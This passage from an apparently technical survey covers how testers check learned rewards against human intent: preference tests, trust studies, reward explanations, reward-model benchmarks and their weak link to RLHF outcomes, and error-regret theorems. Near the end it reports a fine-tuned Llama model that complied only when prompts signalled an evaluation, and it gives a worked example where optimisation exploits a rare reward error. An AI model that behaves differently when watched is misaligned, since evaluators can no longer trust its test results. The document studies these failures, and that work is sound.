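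A tester can avoid this by comparing clips that end in the same state, so that the expected future cancels out, or clips that run until the task is over. The tester can also have the agent judge clips as the person does, counting what it expects to do afterwards. The agent with the mixture would then prefer staying halfway over reaching the goal, since the goal leads to a long wait in the common state. The person prefers reaching the goal, so the tester would see that the agent doesn't match.

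The problem also depends on attaching rewards to states. The person's answers fit equally well with a reward of R(s) + V(s′) − V(s) for each move. This is potential shaping with the value function as the potential, so it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A weighted sum of state features generally cannot express this reward. Learning it imperfectly is also risky, since Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which agents trained on approximations of a similar reward did poorly.

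It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Theorem 1 covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. They expect problems where an agent can rarely revisit the most rewarding states but can linger in states that lead to them. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top. This behavior fits the theory, but the example doesn't measure how people judge clips.

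### Judging actions in critical states

People can also judge an agent's actions directly. Huang and colleagues showed people how each policy acts in its own critical states and asked how much they would trust it.

In their first study, 72 people judged policies for Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to hit a ball. Five groups saw sets of critical states, which the researchers had built to contain at most one flaw each, and a sixth group read only that the policy wins 95% of its games. People trusted the policy much less if they saw it take a wrong action. Their trust did not fall significantly if the set left out an important state or included an unimportant one. Almost half of those who saw a flawless set still said they would take control in a critical state similar to one where they had seen the policy act correctly.

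The failure to notice missing states is the most worrying result for a test of alignment, because the agent's values determine which states appear. An agent that gives no weight to a danger won't list it.

The second study asked 60 people about two driving policies with similar crash rates. The better policy crashed once per 700 time steps and the worse one once per 640. The worse one failed in a few simple traffic situations. One group saw each policy's behaviour in ten critical states, another watched a minute of driving, and a third saw random states. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations.

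Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. Their trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but not significantly. They were less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy, including the one with known failures. With only two policies, the study can't show how often people would approve a misaligned agent.

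### Asking the agent to explain its reward

An agent may act correctly in every familiar situation, but for the wrong reasons. *REVEALE* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose training data contain dogs only when people are walking them. The car stops for them every time, but it may have learned to stop for people with dogs and not for a dog alone.

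Their test uses the query "explain the reward at state s". The answer is the reward in that state and an attribution, which is a number for each feature showing how much it contributed. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), by the same authors, gives a sample answer for a car that meets a person with dogs, in which the combination of pedestrian and dogs gets 0.5, the pedestrian 0.25 and the dogs only 0.15. A tester can infer from the low number for dogs that the car might not stop for a stray dog, without testing that case. If the tester rejects the explanation, the program offers another from a different candidate reward, the tester chooses the better one, and the program updates the learned reward. This repeats until the tester accepts every explanation.

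One form of attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the reward changes with each feature. For a linear reward, the gradient is the list of reward weights, so this query is the same as the question about weights in Brown and colleagues' theorem. Mahmud and colleagues therefore prove that one exact explanation from the tester is enough to determine the reward. Because few people could supply one, the method also accepts a choice between two explanations. Another form, the saliency map, gives the size of each effect but not its sign.

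The tests of the method used five small worlds, each with a misleading pattern in the training data. The table gives average rewards in new test worlds for a standard method that learns only from ranked trajectories and for versions that also use choices between explanations.

| World | Pattern in the training data | Rankings alone | With gradients | With saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
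| LavaLand | Lava never appears | −6.5 | −2.5 | −5.5 | −2.5 |
| DogWalk | Dogs appear only with people | −6.1 | −2.6 | −13.5 | −2.6 |
| WaterWorld | Water is always in the same places | −7.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| AVNav | Roads with good phone reception have more accidents | −29.3 | −26.3 | −26.6 | −24.0 |
| CoinRush | Enemies and coins have fixed colours | 33.3 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |

Gradients led to the best possible result in four of the five worlds. In DogWalk, saliency maps did worse than no explanations, because they showed that dogs matter but not whether meeting one is good or bad. More training data of the same kind did not make up for the lack of explanations. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), a longer paper on this approach, the standard method's accuracy stopped improving after 128 trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks.

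These results measure how well explanations correct a reward, not how reliably a tester can use them to spot a bad reward. Neither 2023 paper reports using human participants, and the longer one assumes that all feedback on explanations is correct. Human testers would need to understand the features and notice when a weight is too low. The 2024 paper lists as future work guarantees that allow for a tester's mistakes.

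## Measurements on language models and their reward models

Language model developers learn rewards from human judgements on a much larger scale than any of these studies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Testers can check whether the reward model matches people's judgements, or investigate what reward the finished language model pursues. Most published measurements concern the reward model.

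### Agreement on held-out pairs

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard way to train one, which assumes that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. The usual test is accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score.

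This is a preference test between trajectories, in which each prompt is a starting state and each answer is a trajectory. Adding a number that depends only on the prompt to the reward doesn't change any comparison, so it correctly leaves the test result unchanged, as shaping should. But the proof for preference tests required questions that cover every boundary between optimal and suboptimal behaviour, and a correct answer to each. Nobody can list those boundaries for a language model, and no reward model gets every pair right, so accuracy only estimates how often the reward model agrees with the labels on pairs like those in the test.

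### The benchmarks and their scores

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In the first five domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model gets a point only if it ranks the right answer first, so guessing gives 25%. The ties domain has prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with only small differences among the right answers.

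Malik and colleagues used programs and language models as the reference agent, rather than a person, because human preferences are subjective. Programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions. Two language models labeled answers for factual accuracy, and the roughly 30% of factual items on which their labels differed were dropped. For mathematics, the researchers combined a majority vote among models with manual checks.

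The best reward model in their paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions. A year later, *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported 85.0% for a language model that consults checklists and runs checking tools before it judges. The same model scored 81.1% without the checklists and tools, and 86.0% when it had them along with material specific to each item.

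Scores depend heavily on the choice of pairs. Chen and colleagues list a Kendall correlation of only 0.13 for the same Skywork model on IF-RewardBench, which compares rankings of answers to prompts with explicit instructions. Skill-RM reaches 0.52. RM-Bench varies the style of the answers, and in its hard pairs the worse answer has the more polished style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results in which an older Skywork model gets 88.9% of the easy pairs right but only 42.1% of the hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. This older model scored 75.3% on RewardBench 2.

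A reward model can also fail because people want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers in which both are good but only one meets a particular user's wishes. A language model wrote one answer to meet those wishes and the other to avoid them. Human raters gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the wishes and the second about 1.5, but both averaged at least 4.3 for general quality. The best judge was right 75.9% of the time in its best domain. However, the main test doesn't give the reward model the user's history, so it partly measures how well the model guesses preferences it has no information about. Adding the raw history made standard reward models less accurate. Converting the history into a list of likely wishes first generally restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

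Newer benchmarks also vary what counts as a correct answer. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long research reports in sets of two, three or four. In one version, the reward model must give the best report the highest score, and in a stricter version it must rank every report correctly. One reward model based on Mistral 7B ranked 60.5% of the pairs correctly. With four reports, it put the best one first 51.5% of the time but ranked all four correctly only 24.2% of the time. The first version resembles a test for exact alignment, while the stricter version resembles a test for a STARC distance of zero.

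### Whether a better score means a better policy

Developers want a reward model's benchmark score to predict how good a language model it will help produce. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the chosen answers. They used a fairly weak language model because stronger models' answers varied too little in quality for the choice to matter much.

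The results were different when they used 17 reward models for RLHF, training a language model called Tulu 3 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Tulu 3's average score on a set of tasks was 54.1 before this training. The table shows five of the reward models. The last two columns average scores over different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

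| Reward model built from | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3, trained on different prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3, with a high learning rate for three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Benchmark scores could be used to identify very bad reward models but not to rank the decent ones. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the trained policy's performance was about 0.72, but without the three lowest scorers it was about −0.72. The highest scorer barely improved the policy, while one that scored 23 points lower improved it by six points. The negative correlation is partly due to the choice of models, since several high scorers were built from a different language model than the one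 being trained. When the reward model and the policy were built from the same language model and had similar training prompts, reward models that scored anywhere from 50 to 69 produced almost equally good policies.

Other measurements also found weak links. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and regret. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between scores on the first RewardBench and results after RLHF among the top models. Three papers from 2026 tried to do better:

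| Benchmark | Use of the reward model | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | Best of 16 | 0.26 |
| Personalized RewardBench | PPO | 0.37 |
| PRMB, on counselling dialogues | Best of N | 0.70 |
| RewardBench 2, on the same dialogues | Best of N | 0.63 |
| Accuracy on three benchmarks in *R-Align* | RLHF | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Accuracy and reasons on one of them | RLHF | 0.95 |

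Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor, but they used only six reward models, and a rank correlation over six items must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The narrow error bars reported for each model's accuracy don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few models. *PRMB* (2026) measured the quality of the chosen replies by how closely their wording resembled a human counsellor's, and its advantage over RewardBench 2 is small.

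The last row of the table is the most promising. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before they choose. Its score gives credit for a right choice only if the reasons also match the reference's. Like asking an agent to explain its reward, this is meant to catch right choices made for the wrong reasons. Accuracy could hardly have correlated with anything in this comparison, though, because all the reward models scored between 73% and 76% on the benchmark.

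### The error-regret theorem

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough average error on the test data guarantees low regret if the data cover every possibility. It also proves that for any fixed error, however small, there are data distributions under which a reward model with that error leads to a policy with high regret.

Both results are easy to derive when the policy only has to choose one answer to one prompt. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let e be the average absolute error of the learned reward on the data, and let p be the probability of the rarest answer in the data. A policy that prefers a worse answer must overrate it, underrate the best answer, or both, and the two errors together must be at least as large as the regret. Each answer has a probability of at least p, so these two errors alone add at least p times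 the regret to the average error. Therefore

regret ≤ e/p.

To keep regret below 0.1 when the rarest answer has a probability of 0.001, the average error must be below 0.0001. For the second result, suppose a worthless answer appears with probability e, for any choice of e. If a learned reward gives this answer the maximum score of 1 and scores every other answer correctly, its average error is only e.

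The guarantee is almost useless for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token answers, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 10⁻⁹⁴.

The following numbers show how a test can miss a rare mistake that then dominates training. The language model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt, and the reward model misjudges only the rarest kind.

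| Answer | Share at the start | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 59.9% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Poor | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Nonsense | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

If a tester draws pairs of answers from the language model and keeps those of different kinds, only 0.4% of the pairs include nonsense. The reward model is right about all the others, so its accuracy is 99.6%. What happens next depends on how hard the developer optimises:

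| Method | Share of nonsense | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.1% | 0.60 |
| Best of 16 | 1.6% | 0.79 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 0.29 |
| Training with penalty β = 0.05 | 8.4% | 0.73 |
| Training with penalty β = 0.02 | 97% | 0.02 |
| Training with no penalty | 100% | 0 |

The penalty is the one used in RLHF, which subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The optimal policy then gives each answer its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In this example, a strong penalty keeps nonsense rare but a weaker one does not, and the tester cannot tell from an accuracy of 99.6% which penalty is strong enough. Fluri and colleagues proved that the mismatch between error and regret can persist under this kind of penalty. EPIC failed in the same way on the Mirage reward.

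The example may also explain why benchmark scores predict best-of-16 results better than RLHF results. A reward model error that affects one answer in a thousand will rarely affect any of the 16 answers being compared.

### Errors that training never reaches

The theorem applies to fully optimised policies, but real training stops early. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a policy changes during training. In the simplest version of its model, an answer's logit (the number that determines its probability) grows at a rate equal to the answer's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. In the example above, the good answer's logit initially grows at 0.12 per unit of time and the nonsense answer's at 0.0004, about 300 times more slowly.

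They proved that rare errors hardly matter if training is short enough. Suppose the learned and true rewards differ by at most Δ, and only on answers whose total starting probability is at most

2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

where B is the size of the largest feature vector. Then, up to time T, the policies trained on the two rewards differ by at most ε in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. With B = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.05, this covers the nonsense answer until T = 0.46. Each further unit of time makes the permitted probability about 22,000 times smaller.

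This result is consistent with Fluri and colleagues' because the nonsense answer still has the highest learned reward, and enough training will eventually produce it. It means the damage from an error depends on the starting policy and the length of training, which accuracy doesn't measure. The proof assumes a single prompt and exact gradients, but Shang and colleagues found similar effects in experiments with real language models.

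Some reward model errors even help training. Training can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on a mediocre answer that the policy already gives often, and a reward model that wrongly scores this answer low helps the policy avoid it. Shang and colleagues therefore designed versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by how much it harms training. These usually correlated better with results after RLHF than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

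Training with a reward model can be slow even if the model makes no ranking errors. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own answers. If v is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit on the time is ten times larger. Accuracy does not measure this variance because it depends only on the order of the scores. Rescaling all the scores may not help, because a reward model can give very different scores to answers that the policy never produces and nearly equal scores to those it does.

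The same reward model can produce high reward variance for one language model and low variance for another, so Razin and colleagues conclude that no evaluation of a reward model by itself can show how well it will work for training. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that reward models did badly in PPO when they were built from a different language model than the one being trained, but they did not test whether variance was the cause.

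### Inferring a language model's reward from its behaviour

A finished language model has no reward function that a tester can read. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to infer one from behaviour, using language models trained on a known reward so that they could check the result. The six models came from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families and had 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The reward was the negative of a toxicity score from a separate classifier. Before this training, 12% to 26% of the models' continuations of high-risk prompts were toxic. Afterwards, the rate was 2% or less for most models.

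The audit has three stages:

1. *Infer.* For each prompt, collect one continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model and one from the original. Represent each text by features φ, the average of the language model's internal states, and assume that the reward is θ·φ. Start from a normal distribution over the weights θ, and treat each pair as evidence that the trained model's text has the higher reward, using the same preference formula as for reward models. The result is a distribution over θ, not a single estimate.
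2. *Check.* Split the pairs into five rounds and use the result of each round as the starting point for the next. Measure whether the distribution narrows, and whether uncertainty rises for unusual texts.
3. *Use.* Train the original model on the average inferred reward and compare the outcome with training on the true reward.

The inferred reward separated toxic from non-toxic texts, and did so better for larger models. With the largest model, training on the reward from the second round or later reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. Training on the first-round reward produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which are non-toxic but useless. That reward already separated many toxic texts from harmless ones, so this is a small real example of a reward that looks informative on a test but fails when a model is trained on it.

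The second-stage checks are weaker evidence than they appear. With this prior and preference formula, the best-fitting distribution can only narrow from round to round, even if the pairs contradict each other, so narrowing does not show that the reward is right. Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the reward's uncertainty and a text's distance from the training data. But for a linear reward, the variance and the squared distance are both weighted sums of products of features, so they would rise together for almost any data.

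The third stage is the best evidence, but it compares toxicity and training curves, not the rewards themselves. Training on two different rewards can reduce toxicity equally even if the rewards differ on everything else. Most of the original models' texts were not toxic, so many pairs may have given the auditor information about other effects of training. A reward distance on new texts, or the regret under the true reward, would have measured the match more directly.

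### Assumptions that fail for language models

The proofs about reward weights assume that the two agents share features, but the features in *The Alignment Auditor* are a network's internal states, which a person does not share. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that weak features can hide the structure of the task. The better results with larger models could therefore reflect better features rather than a clearer objective.

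The proofs also assumed a rational agent, but a language model samples its answers, and the penalty in RLHF keeps it from giving only the highest-scoring one. If training reached the optimum of the penalised objective, a tester could still recover the reward by comparing the probabilities before and after. In the example with β = 0.05, the share of nonsense rises from 0.1% to 8.35% and that of good answers from 59.9% to 91.64%, so the difference between their learned rewards is

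0.05 × [ln(8.35/0.1) − ln(91.64/59.9)] = 0.2,

which is correct. This requires the starting model, β and complete optimisation. The results of Shang and colleagues give reason to doubt the last of these, since training can stall at a mediocre answer. Many language models also go through several stages of training with different objectives, so there may be no single reward to recover. On the other side of the comparison, the users of Ma and colleagues do not share a single reference reward.

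Finally, the tests work only if the agent behaves the same way outside them. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a version of Llama-3.2-3B, produced by ordinary fine-tuning on examples, that complied perfectly when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation but behaved differently when the signal was only implicit. This shows that such models are possible but doesn't show how common they are. A model might also react to the signal only because its training happened to link certain prompts with careful answers, and the test results would look the same.

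Developers can tune a reward model to a public benchmark, even though the model itself cannot plan to pass a test. Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench. The two scores agreed more closely for their own models, which they had not tuned to either version, than for other groups' models. They see this as a possible sign that developers had optimised for the old version.
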